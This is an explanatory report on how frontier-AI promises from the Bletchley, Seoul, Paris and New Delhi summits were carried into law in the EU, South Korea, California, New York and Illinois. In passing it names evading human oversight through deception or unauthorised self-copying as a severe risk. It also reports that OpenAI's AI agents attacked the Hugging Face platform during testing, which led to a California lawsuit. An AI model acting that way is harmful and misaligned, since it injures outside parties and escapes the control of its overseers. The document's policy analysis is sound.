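# From AI Summit Declarations to Binding Law: Which Frontier Risk Commitments Survived, and Why

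## What the summits promised and which laws followed

Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments held four international summits on artificial intelligence, first at Bletchley Park in England, then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The first two dealt mainly with frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability) and the worst harm they might do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping their developer's control. Governments and companies made legally unenforceable promises to test such models for dangerous capabilities, decide in advance how much risk is too much, and share what they learned.

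In the same years, the European Union, South Korea and the US states of California, New York and Illinois passed statutes that require companies building frontier models to do some of what was promised. Some promises appear in these laws almost word for word, some were reduced to a duty to publish a document, and others have no counterpart in law. Britain, which hosted the first summit, has no such statute.

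### Soft law, statutes, delegated rules and codes

Lawyers use the term soft law for written commitments that carry no legal penalty for breach, such as summit declarations and company pledges. A government that ignores one may still be embarrassed, and officials who draft a bill like to borrow wording that the industry has already accepted. When a soft-law commitment becomes a binding duty, the process is called hardening.

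When legislators pass a law, or statute, they often leave numbers and procedures to a ministry or agency, which sets them in a delegated rule, a binding regulation issued under a power in the statute. South Korea's AI statute puts extra safety duties on very large AI systems, and the science ministry set the number that defines "very large" in a decree. New York's legislators wrote their threshold into the statute itself but gave a new state office the power to add reporting requirements by regulation. A ministry can usually revise a number in a decree faster than a legislature can amend one in a statute.

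The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models sets out one acceptable way for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and developers that sign and follow the Code can use it to show the European Commission that they comply. Those that refuse to sign have the same duties and must prove compliance in some other way.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The first summit, held on November 1 and 2, 2023, produced two texts. The better known is the Declaration, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to it, including the United States, China, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, but not Russia. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

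The governments wrote in the Declaration that "particular safety risks" arise at the frontier of AI, from deliberate misuse and from failures of control. They singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Their commitments were modest. They resolved to keep cooperating, to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, and to meet again in 2024. Their agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and national policies to address them, though they added that those policies might differ with national circumstances. They also affirmed that companies at the frontier have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and encouraged them to be open about how they plan to measure and limit harmful capabilities. No company signed the Declaration, so it did not commit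 any of them to these measures.

The other text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is narrower but more important for the later history of testing. It is the British chair's summary of what a smaller group agreed on November 2, when it met to discuss the testing of new models. The group included leaders from ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States) and the EU. China and all the developing countries that had joined the Declaration were absent, but this time companies attended: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

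According to the chair, participants acknowledged that new models need rigorous risk assessment before and after release, and that developers are responsible for designing and running safety tests. Governments recognized "their increasing role" in ensuring that outsiders also evaluate frontier models developed in their countries. They planned to share the results, if they could do so safely, with countries where the model would be released. They also planned to invest in their own testing capacity and to work toward common methods and, in time, common standards.

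Nearly all of this is qualified. Governments would act "depending on their circumstances", in line with local law, and "as appropriate". The document is also a very weak form of soft law, since it is a chair's statement of session outcomes and so carries no signatures. Still, it assigns external testing to identifiable governments, which the Declaration does not. Britain also launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit, and the institute's first milestone was to have an evaluation process ready for the models due in 2024. *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (Privacy Laws & Business, 2023) reports that the United States announced its own institute at the same summit.

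A safety institute, as governments now use the term, is a public body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. It is usually not a regulator. The British and American institutes began without statutory power to demand a model from a company, so they needed the company's agreement to get access. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

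### Seoul, May 2024

The second summit, on May 21 and 22, 2024, produced three government texts and a separate set of company commitments. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) reproduces all three government texts.

On the first day, leaders from the EU and the same ten countries that had taken part in the testing session at Bletchley agreed to the Seoul Declaration and to an annex on scientific cooperation, the Seoul Statement of Intent. The Declaration gave innovation and inclusivity equal standing with safety, a first sign of where the series was heading. It also supported efforts to create or expand safety institutes. The annex refers to an international network linking those institutes and lists steps that "may include" sharing information about models, monitoring safety incidents, and exchanging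 or jointly building evaluations.

On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Mexico and New Zealand were new since Bletchley, while China, Brazil and Ireland were missing. China's absence matters most, because the ministers went into more detail than governments had before. They named two capabilities that could pose severe risks: meaningfully helping non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by deception or by a model copying itself without permission. They recognized a role for governments in identifying thresholds, the levels at which a risk would be severe without adequate measures against it, and stated an "ambition" to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

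Companies made their own promises in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on May 21, 2024. The official text is on the UK government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, has a copy under the same title (2024). Sixteen companies agreed at the start: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. They include companies from South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, France and Canada, but only one from China.

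The British government extended the list on February 7, 2025, three days before the Paris summit. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) identified the additions as Nvidia, Magic and two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai. They did not include DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose app had caused a sharp fall in Nvidia's share price shortly before.

The companies agreed to follow eight commitments and to publish a safety framework before the summit in France showing how they had done so. A safety framework describes how a company assesses and limits severe risks from its models.

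| Commitment | What the company undertakes to do |
|---|---|
| I | Assess the risks of its frontier models across their life cycle, including before release and, as appropriate, before and during training |
| II | Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and monitor how close its models come to them |
| III | Explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds, including by securing unreleased model weights |
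| IV | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy the model at all |
| V | Keep investing in its ability to carry out I to IV |
| VI | Adhere to I to V, with internal governance, assigned roles and sufficient resources |
| VII | Be publicly transparent about how it implements I to VI, with exceptions for risky or commercially sensitive details, and share more with trusted actors such as its home government |
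| VIII | Explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing its models' risks, its framework and its adherence to that framework |

Commitment IV is the most demanding sentence in any of the summit texts because it commits a company to not building a product, while elsewhere governments only "recognize" and "encourage". But the company also sets the threshold that triggers the commitment. Commitment II calls for "input from trusted actors", including home governments, only as appropriate, and the preamble lets companies change their approach if they explain the change publicly. The text appoints nobody to check compliance, and a company could satisfy the wording of Commitment VIII, on outside scrutiny, by explaining that it has no outside scrutiny.

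The same preamble lists eight "current best practices", including testing by internal and external attackers (red-teaming), protection of model weights against theft, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, and ways to tell users when audio or images are AI-generated. These follow, almost item by item, the pledges that seven American companies made to the White House in July 2023. The numbered commitments on thresholds and on stopping were new in Seoul.

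No state took on any obligation under the Seoul Commitments. The leaders merely "note" them in their own declaration. AGORA, using its categories for legislation, still lists the commitments as a document that a private company has proposed but nobody has enacted, which is a reasonable description of their legal force.

### Paris and New Delhi: from safety to action and impact

The summits' official titles changed. Britain had hosted an AI Safety Summit. France, with India as co-chair, held an AI Action Summit on February 10 and 11, 2025, and India held an AI Impact Summit in February 2026.

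At the end of the Paris meeting, states and international organizations published the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which places no duties on companies. Its priorities are digital divides, sustainable development, the future of work and the environment. The version on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada gives its main principles as science, solutions (with a focus on open AI models) and policy standards. Safety appears as one adjective in a list that also includes "human-centric" and "ethical". The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, described the text as building on Bletchley and Seoul. That description is generous, because the signatories commended the earlier summits and noted the companies' voluntary commitments but added nothing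 to them. The statement also omits the proposals on risk thresholds that ministers had hoped to have ready for Paris.

Outlets reported different numbers of signatories, probably because some signed late. Business Standard (2025) reported 58 countries plus the EU and the African Union. Two days after the summit, Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) listed 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reported 64 signatories, including China.

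The United States and the United Kingdom both refused to sign the Paris statement, and their absence attracted more attention than the number of signatories. Their reasons differed. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and avoided the harder questions about national security. The United States objected to the statement's general direction, and Vice President JD Vance, speaking in Paris for an administration then three weeks old, warned against excessive regulation.

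A year later both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did China, Russia and Iran. No summit text in the series has had wider support. The final list in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has 89 endorsers: 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) gave an earlier count of 88.

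The New Delhi declaration also commits its signatories to less on frontier risk than any of the others. The word "frontier" occurs eight times in the Bletchley Declaration, but "frontier", "risk" and "safety" never occur in the New Delhi one. A short passage on "Secure and Trusted AI" recognizes the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in its few pages, describing charters, platforms and guiding principles of which the governments mostly "take note".

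Companies made a separate set of promises in India, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. According to Nolan, they agreed to publish anonymized data on how people use their AI systems, so researchers can study the effects on jobs and productivity, and to improve the testing of models in underrepresented languages and cultures. Unlike the similarly named Seoul Commitments, the New Delhi ones don't mention thresholds or holding back a model. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long argued for AI regulation, told Nolan it was a good sign "that there were any commitments at all". Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, said that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control more urgently than ever, but that none of this reached the official outcome.

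*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) attributes the change in agenda to the way the summits work: each host sets the agenda, governance is informal, and the secretariat is ad hoc. Under those conditions, a British government worried about catastrophic risk can hold a safety summit, and an Indian government that wants investment and wider access to AI can hold one focused on those goals. Some policymakers told Nolan that the New Delhi event felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting. The number of signatories also rose as the content on frontier risk fell, which may be partly because a larger group can agree only on less. The Seoul Ministerial Statement is evidence against that as the main cause, since it had nearly as many parties as the Bletchley Declaration and was much more specific.

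The US position also changed. In New Delhi, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected centralized oversight of AI and urged other countries to build on American technology. Any text his government could endorse was unlikely to include much about international limits on frontier models. The summits have hosts through 2028, but they have produced no new promise about severe risk since Seoul, and the new obligations since then have come from legislatures.

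### Five laws

The summits alone do not explain the EU's AI Act, though the order of dates may suggest that they caused the laws. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, well before anyone planned a summit at Bletchley Park. Negotiators later added rules for general-purpose models and settled them in December 2023, a month after that summit. EU ministers gave the Act final approval on May 21, 2024, the day leaders met in Seoul.

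In the United States, state legislators explicitly linked their laws to developers' voluntary practice. In the opening findings of SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, California's legislators observed that major developers had already "voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They added that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail, and concluded that reporting had to be mandatory. New York's legislators adopted the same finding almost word for word in the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate). California's text does not mention Seoul, but most of the large American developers had promised there to publish such a framework.

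The EU AI Act's strictest rules for frontier models apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk that a highly capable model causes large-scale harm to public health, safety, security or fundamental rights. The Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps used to measure computing work. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

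The duties have applied since August 2, 2025. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models for the first year, and developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models that were already on the market when the duties began into compliance. Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice, which the Commission published on July 10, 2025. Its safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI signed the whole Code that summer. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, although it had agreed to the Seoul Commitments.

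South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on January 22, 2026. Like the EU's law, it is broad, with rules on labeling AI-generated content and on "high-impact" uses such as hiring and health care. It covers frontier models as "high-performance" AI. According to the law firm Cooley, the Ministry of Science and ICT used the enforcement decree to set the threshold for this category at 10²⁶ operations or more, and operators above it may have to run a risk management plan and report the results to the ministry. The law also applies to foreign companies whose systems affect users in Korea. Larger ones must appoint a local agent, for instance those with total revenue above one trillion won (about $681 million) or more than a million Korean users a day.

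**California.** Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The law sets no starting date, so it took effect on January 1, 2026, under the state's general rule. Unlike the European and Korean acts, it deals almost entirely with frontier models, apart from a plan for a public computing cluster.

New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) lists the amendment as chapter 96 of that year's laws.

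The amendment replaced the substance of the first version with text close to California's. The first version would have taken effect ninety days after becoming law, in March 2026, while the final Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Penalties fell to a tenth of their original level. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the first version allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

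The final text of New York's law has no cost test and defines catastrophe by harm to more than 50 people, the same figure as California's. Some descriptions still follow the superseded version. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a memo from the law firm Skadden, states that New York's law applies only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing and sets the figure at 100 people.

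Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, when large developers must begin registering with the state. Their duties to publish a framework and hire an independent auditor begin a year later.

| Law | Adopted | Applies from | Compute threshold (training operations) | Revenue threshold | Regulator | Maximum penalty |
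|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | June 13, 2024 | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 | More than 10²⁵ (presumption) | None | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | December 26, 2024 (promulgated January 21, 2025) | January 22, 2026; one-year grace period for fines | At least 10²⁶ (set by decree) | None for the safety duties | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (about $21,000) |
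| California, SB 53 | September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | More than 10²⁶ | More than $500 million a year for the main duties | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General sues | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | December 19, 2025; final version March 27, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | More than 10²⁶ | More than $500 million a year for the main duties | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General sues | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
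| Illinois, SB 315 | July 6, 2026 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | More than 10²⁶ | More than $500 million a year for the main duties | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General sues | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

As of early December 2026, only the European Commission and California's Attorney General can seek these penalties. Korea's grace period has not ended, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027.

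The summits and the laws identify frontier models differently. At Seoul, the companies defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so the definition changes as the technology advances. The statutes use a fixed amount of training computation as a threshold. A company can work out in advance whether a model will cross it, but the threshold does not measure danger and becomes outdated. Europe's threshold is a tenth of the others, so it covers more models. The European Commission can change it by delegated act, and the Korean ministry set its own by decree. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

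The governments at Bletchley counted certain specialized systems as frontier AI if they could cause comparable harm, but all three American laws apply only to models with broad training data and general outputs. A powerful tool built solely for biological design would therefore fall outside them, however much computation went into it.

Only the American laws have a revenue threshold. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer" and must give the state some basic information. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties, including the safety framework. New York and Illinois also divide the cost of administering their laws among the large developers. New York exempts universities engaged in academic research.

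The maximum penalties differ by several orders of magnitude. For a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, the European maximum is €300 million. California's is $1 million, or 0.01% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, although the state can seek it for each violation. Korea's is far smaller, enough to pay one engineer for only a short time, and Cooley lists only a few grounds for imposing it: failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a local agent, and defying an order or an inspection. The ministry's power to order the suspension of a service that threatens safety is a stronger sanction.

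All three states require frontier developers of any size to report critical safety incidents, but their civil penalty clauses for failing to report apply only to large developers. A start-up with a model above the compute threshold and revenues under $500 million has a legal duty to report, but would face no fine under these clauses if it did not.

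## What counts as a commitment surviving

Some legal duties, such as a start-up's duty to report incidents, are weaker than others, and political scientists have terms for describing these differences. They devised the terms for treaties and left out something important to summit promises, but their vocabulary is still the best place to begin.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes how law-like a rule is along three dimensions. Obligation means the rule legally binds its parties, so others can judge their conduct by legal standards and procedures. Precision means the rule states clearly what it requires. Delegation means someone other than the parties, such as a court or an agency, has authority to interpret and apply the rule.

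Each is a matter of degree, and a rule can be strong on one and weak on another. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War agreement on security and cooperation in Europe, was moderately precise but expressly non-binding. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was binding but vague. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol made the same regime much more precise but still delegated little authority. The Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute, forbids "conspiracies in restraint of trade" and barely defines them, but it is still hard law because courts have spent more than a century working out what the phrase means.

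By these measures, the Seoul Commitments have no legal obligation and no delegation. They are fairly precise in places, for instance in calling for thresholds whose breach can be assessed. California's SB 53 is high on obligation and delegates enforcement to the Attorney General and the courts, but its precision is uneven. It uses exact figures to define which companies it covers, but lets those companies decide the substance of most of the ten topics it lists for a safety framework.

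The EU AI Act is vaguer still. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the four duties that the Act adds for the most capable models as broadly worded, with no details about how to comply. That is not necessarily a weakness. The article *The Concept of International Delegation* notes that precision makes a rule more law-like but may also be a sign of low delegation. A text that settles more in advance leaves less for a regulator to decide.

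Abbott and colleagues deliberately defined legalization without reference to a rule's content, its strictness or whether anyone obeys it. They wanted to ask whether legalization improves compliance, which would be circular if the definition included compliance. On their account, a declaration that binds nobody could have "exactly the same substantive content" as a statute.

A binding rule with no earlier promise behind it is harder to handle when tracing commitments than the opposite case. SB 53 requires developers to include their website address in the report they publish with each new model. For large developers, this rule is binding, exact and enforceable in court, but it doesn't correspond to any commitment made in Seoul.

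### Four questions and five outcomes

Judging whether a promise survived requires comparing its content and strictness as well as its legal form. The four questions below are a way to do that for one promise in one jurisdiction at a time. They were written for this reference and are not an established measure.

1. Does the content of the promise reappear as a duty?
2. Does the duty bind the same party?
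3. Is it as demanding as the promise?
4. Can an outsider penalize a breach?

"The same party" means the same kind of actor, such as frontier developers, since the statutes name no companies. "As demanding" refers to the range of models and risks covered, the standard required and the exceptions, not to precision. In an example from Abbott and colleagues, an instruction to drive slowly may slow traffic more than a limit of 55 miles per hour, if drivers normally do 50 and take "slowly" to mean 40. "An outsider" is a regulator, prosecutor or court with legal power to impose consequences, so a think tank that gives a company a bad grade does not count.

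| Outcome | Answers that lead to it |
|---|---|
| Kept | Yes to all four; the duty may also go further than the promise |
| Narrowed | The law requires the promised conduct, but from fewer developers, to a lower standard or without a penalty |
| Turned into disclosure | The company promised to do something, and the law requires it only to publish or report what it does |
| Moved to guidance or an institute's mandate | The party that made the promise has no duty, but the content appears in official advice, a voluntary code or the tasks of a public body |
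| Dropped | There is no duty, and no official text in force takes up the content |

A promise to publish something counts as kept if the law requires its publication. "Kept" describes what the law requires, not how companies behave, so a company may break a promise counted as kept or still honor one counted as dropped.

The outcomes also do not rate whether a law is better or worse than the original commitment. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report on the three state laws, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. If that is correct, legislators may have improved on a promise by turning it into a disclosure requirement.

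### A worked example: risk thresholds in California

In Commitment II of the Seoul text, as reproduced by AGORA, the companies committed to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The matching clause in AGORA's copy of SB 53 covers one of the ten topics that a large developer must address in its published safety framework. The developer must describe how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for judging whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk".

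The content reappears in a different form. In Seoul, a threshold was the level at which a company would call a risk intolerable. The California clause uses thresholds to identify when a model may be capable of contributing to a catastrophe, and doesn't require the developer to say how much danger would be too much. The companies in Seoul also agreed to monitor how close their models came to a threshold, explain how they had chosen it, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. The California clause includes none of this.

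The Seoul Commitments and SB 53 apply to roughly the same parties. The Seoul Commitments apply to the twenty companies that signed them, wherever they are based, while SB 53 applies to any developer above its compute and revenue thresholds, whether or not it signed. It is hard to tell how many signatories exceed those thresholds. CSIS, using May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI, found only three models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, all from xAI or OpenAI. Companies seldom publish their training compute, so the true number is probably higher, but outsiders have no reliable way to check. The legislature evidently saw this difficulty, since it requires California's Department of Technology, when recommending changes to the definitions, to consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify who is covered.

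California's duty is less demanding than the Seoul commitment. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also happen in one of a few listed ways, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The Seoul text refers to "severe risks" and gives no figure, so a company could set its thresholds at far smaller harms.

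Someone outside the company can penalize a breach. The Attorney General can sue a large developer that publishes no compliant framework or "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework".

The outcome is therefore "narrowed". The statute requires the developer to "implement" and "comply with" what it has written, so a company that published its thresholds and then ignored them would violate it, even though it would satisfy a pure disclosure law. One could still argue for "turned into disclosure", because the framework is mainly required to be descriptive.

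### Hard cases

That verdict needs some defense because it treats a company's own rules as law. Tyler Johnston, whose nonprofit the Midas Project monitors AI companies, has said of SB 53 that "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are", though his group has also used the law.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year. In a framework published in May 2026, OpenAI committed to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under a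 different internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project said that policy has no assessment for loss of control.

Before 2026 this dispute would have been about a broken promise, but it now involves a possible fine, so a rule OpenAI wrote for itself counts as a duty. The weakness is that OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by promising less in May. It may also rewrite the framework at any time, provided it publishes any material change within 30 days and justifies it. A specific promise that survives only through such rules therefore counts as narrowed at best.

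A state can also have the power to penalize a company without using it. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, after the company's AI agents attacked the platform Hugging Face during testing. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies, which sounds very much like a violation of SB 53. But the caption cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. For the fourth question, it is enough that the Attorney General could have used SB 53.

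The EU's Code of Practice raises a different problem because it is voluntary but tied to a binding statute, the AI Act. The sensible test is whether the Commission could penalize a company that refused to sign the Code for failing to do what it promises. The Commission could do so if the company failed to assess and mitigate systemic risk, because the Act itself requires this. According to CSIS, the Code also requires outside evaluation of models, with exceptions for models similar to ones already considered safe and for developers that cannot find qualified evaluators, but the Act treats such evaluation only as a valuable option. A promise that appears only in the Code has therefore moved to guidance, however strong the signatories' reasons for following it.

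State laws can shape practice nationwide. Anyone can read online the framework that a developer publishes for California, and it applies to the developer's frontier models wherever people use them. In the signing statement quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Governor Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states and wrote of shaping AI policy "beyond our borders", especially while there was no comprehensive federal framework.

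Even so, this counts only as a California outcome, because Congress could override it. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a draft bill from that June that would override state laws on AI development for three years.

Outcomes in this report describe the law as of December 2026, so the reporting duty in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 counts as dropped. The October 2023 order required developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the federal government, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. CSIS notes that the order's compute threshold is still the reference point for most state bills, but a threshold only determines which models a law covers, so reusing it does not preserve the reporting duty.

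### Resemblance and descent

A legal duty still counts as survival even if the legislature might have passed it without any summit, because the four questions compare only texts and powers. Whether the summits caused the laws is a separate question that needs different evidence.

Writers on soft law often fail to distinguish between a law that resembles earlier soft law and one that derives from it. Pasqua argues in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* that the AI Act's requirements on transparency, accountability and fundamental rights "can be traced back to" ethics guidelines that an EU expert group wrote in 2019, and that soft law therefore "directly informed" the binding rules. He may well be right, but his evidence is that the guidelines came first and contain similar ideas. His argument about the Council of Europe's AI convention is stronger because he can point to a committee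 that consulted widely on a future legal framework, and to a paper on what that framework might contain.

Two texts can also resemble each other because both borrowed from a third. The phrase "unreleased model weights" appears in both the Seoul Commitments and SB 53's list of framework topics, and it is unusual enough that coincidence is unlikely. However, the American companies had already used it in their White House pledges of July 2023, and California's drafters could have taken it from there without reading the Seoul text.

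CSIS makes a broader version of this argument, attributing the similarity of frontier AI rules to "coevolution", in which the same people and companies took part in several processes at once. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and shortly afterwards began chairing a working group on the EU's Code. The Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani was vice chair of another working group on the Code and co-wrote the report on frontier AI that Newsom commissioned after the veto. With this much overlap among the people involved, similar clauses would be likely with or without a summit.

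The findings at the start of SB 53 also credit that report. They don't mention Seoul, but this is only weak evidence against a link, because legislators choose which influences to acknowledge.

### Methods of tracing

The simplest method is to compare clauses side by side, which is good for showing what each document includes and what it leaves out. CSIS did this with nine documents: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code, the Seoul Commitments and a legislative proposal from Anthropic. It found four elements in all of them: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation.

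Whether a commitment counts as surviving depends a lot on the categories used, however. CSIS groups risk thresholds with document retention and incident reporting as measures that appear in most of the legislation but "not necessarily" in the Seoul Commitments, even though Commitment II is entirely about thresholds. CSIS's broad categories would also treat California's thresholds, which serve as a warning, as the same thing as Seoul's, which set a limit.

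Rubric scoring is meant to measure how fully a commitment was kept by awarding points or grades against a fixed list of criteria. The Midas Project has graded companies on how well they respect the Seoul Commitments. According to CSIS, Anthropic received a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse. Grades make companies easy to compare, but they depend on how the rubric's writer weights each criterion, and a single letter doesn't show which promise a company broke.

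A bill's score can also go out of date. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) presents the unedited output of Claude Opus 4.1, an AI model that scored SB 53 against a list of principles in August 2025. The version it scored defined "dangerous capability", but the enacted text does not. Any points that depended on that definition do not apply to the enacted law.

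The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto uses a three-point scale to check whether governments do what they promise at G20 summits. Raina and Batra (2024) applied it in *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* to a pledge to promote international cooperation on AI and further discussion of its international governance. A member scored +1 for doing both, 0 for cooperation without the governance discussions and −1 for neither. The 2023 summit was a general G20 meeting, held more than two years before the AI summit in the same city.

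All twenty G20 members scored +1. Existing initiatives and verbal reaffirmations could count. Argentina's evidence included a seminar on web accessibility and AI, and a UN resolution adopted by consensus in the General Assembly, which the other G20 countries could also cite. The scale measures whether a government acted at all within a set period, but not how hard the promise was to keep. This promise was so easy that the scores do not distinguish between governments. The scores also measure conduct rather than law, so a government could earn full marks without passing any legislation.

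Automated text similarity makes it practical to compare large collections of documents. The basic version counts the runs of words that two texts share. It would quickly find New York's near copy of California's finding about voluntary frameworks. It would miss the worked example above almost completely, because the longest run of words shared by Commitment II and the California thresholds clause is "assess whether". Newer methods turn each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and they would probably match the two clauses. But they could easily rate a duty to set a limit and a duty to describe one as near equivalents, even though that difference decides the outcome. Neither method shows which text came first, or whether both have a common source.

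Process tracing follows a clause through successive drafts, amendments, hearings and letters to find out who changed it and why. It is slow, but it can reveal requirements that legislators considered and dropped, which a comparison of final texts cannot. According to CSIS, SB 53 did not at first require developers to retain a third-party evaluator, but legislators added the requirement in July 2025 and removed it before passage. In New York, the first version of the RAISE Act included the same requirement, and legislators dropped it after fierce opposition.

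The drafting record can also show where a bill came from. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, three advocacy groups, as the bill's source. It also dates the amendments that created the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act to September 5, 2025, less than four weeks before Newsom signed the bill. These details help a researcher decide whom to interview and which weeks to ask about. But private negotiations leave few documents, and even a complete record would not show what California would have passed without the Seoul summit.

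## The promise to publish a safety framework

According to AGORA's copy of the Seoul Commitments, the companies promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the summit in France, which opened on February 10, 2025. This was the clearest deadline in the commitments, and outsiders could check whether a company had met it just by looking for the framework.

### Who published, and how trackers graded the results

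In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, listed eleven companies with a published framework in its *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, whose document was a draft. All eleven had agreed to the Seoul Commitments, which left nine of the twenty signatories without a published framework. Three of the nine, Nvidia, MiniMax and 01.ai, had signed only three days before the summit. The other six, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai, had signed the previous May and had almost nine months to publish one.

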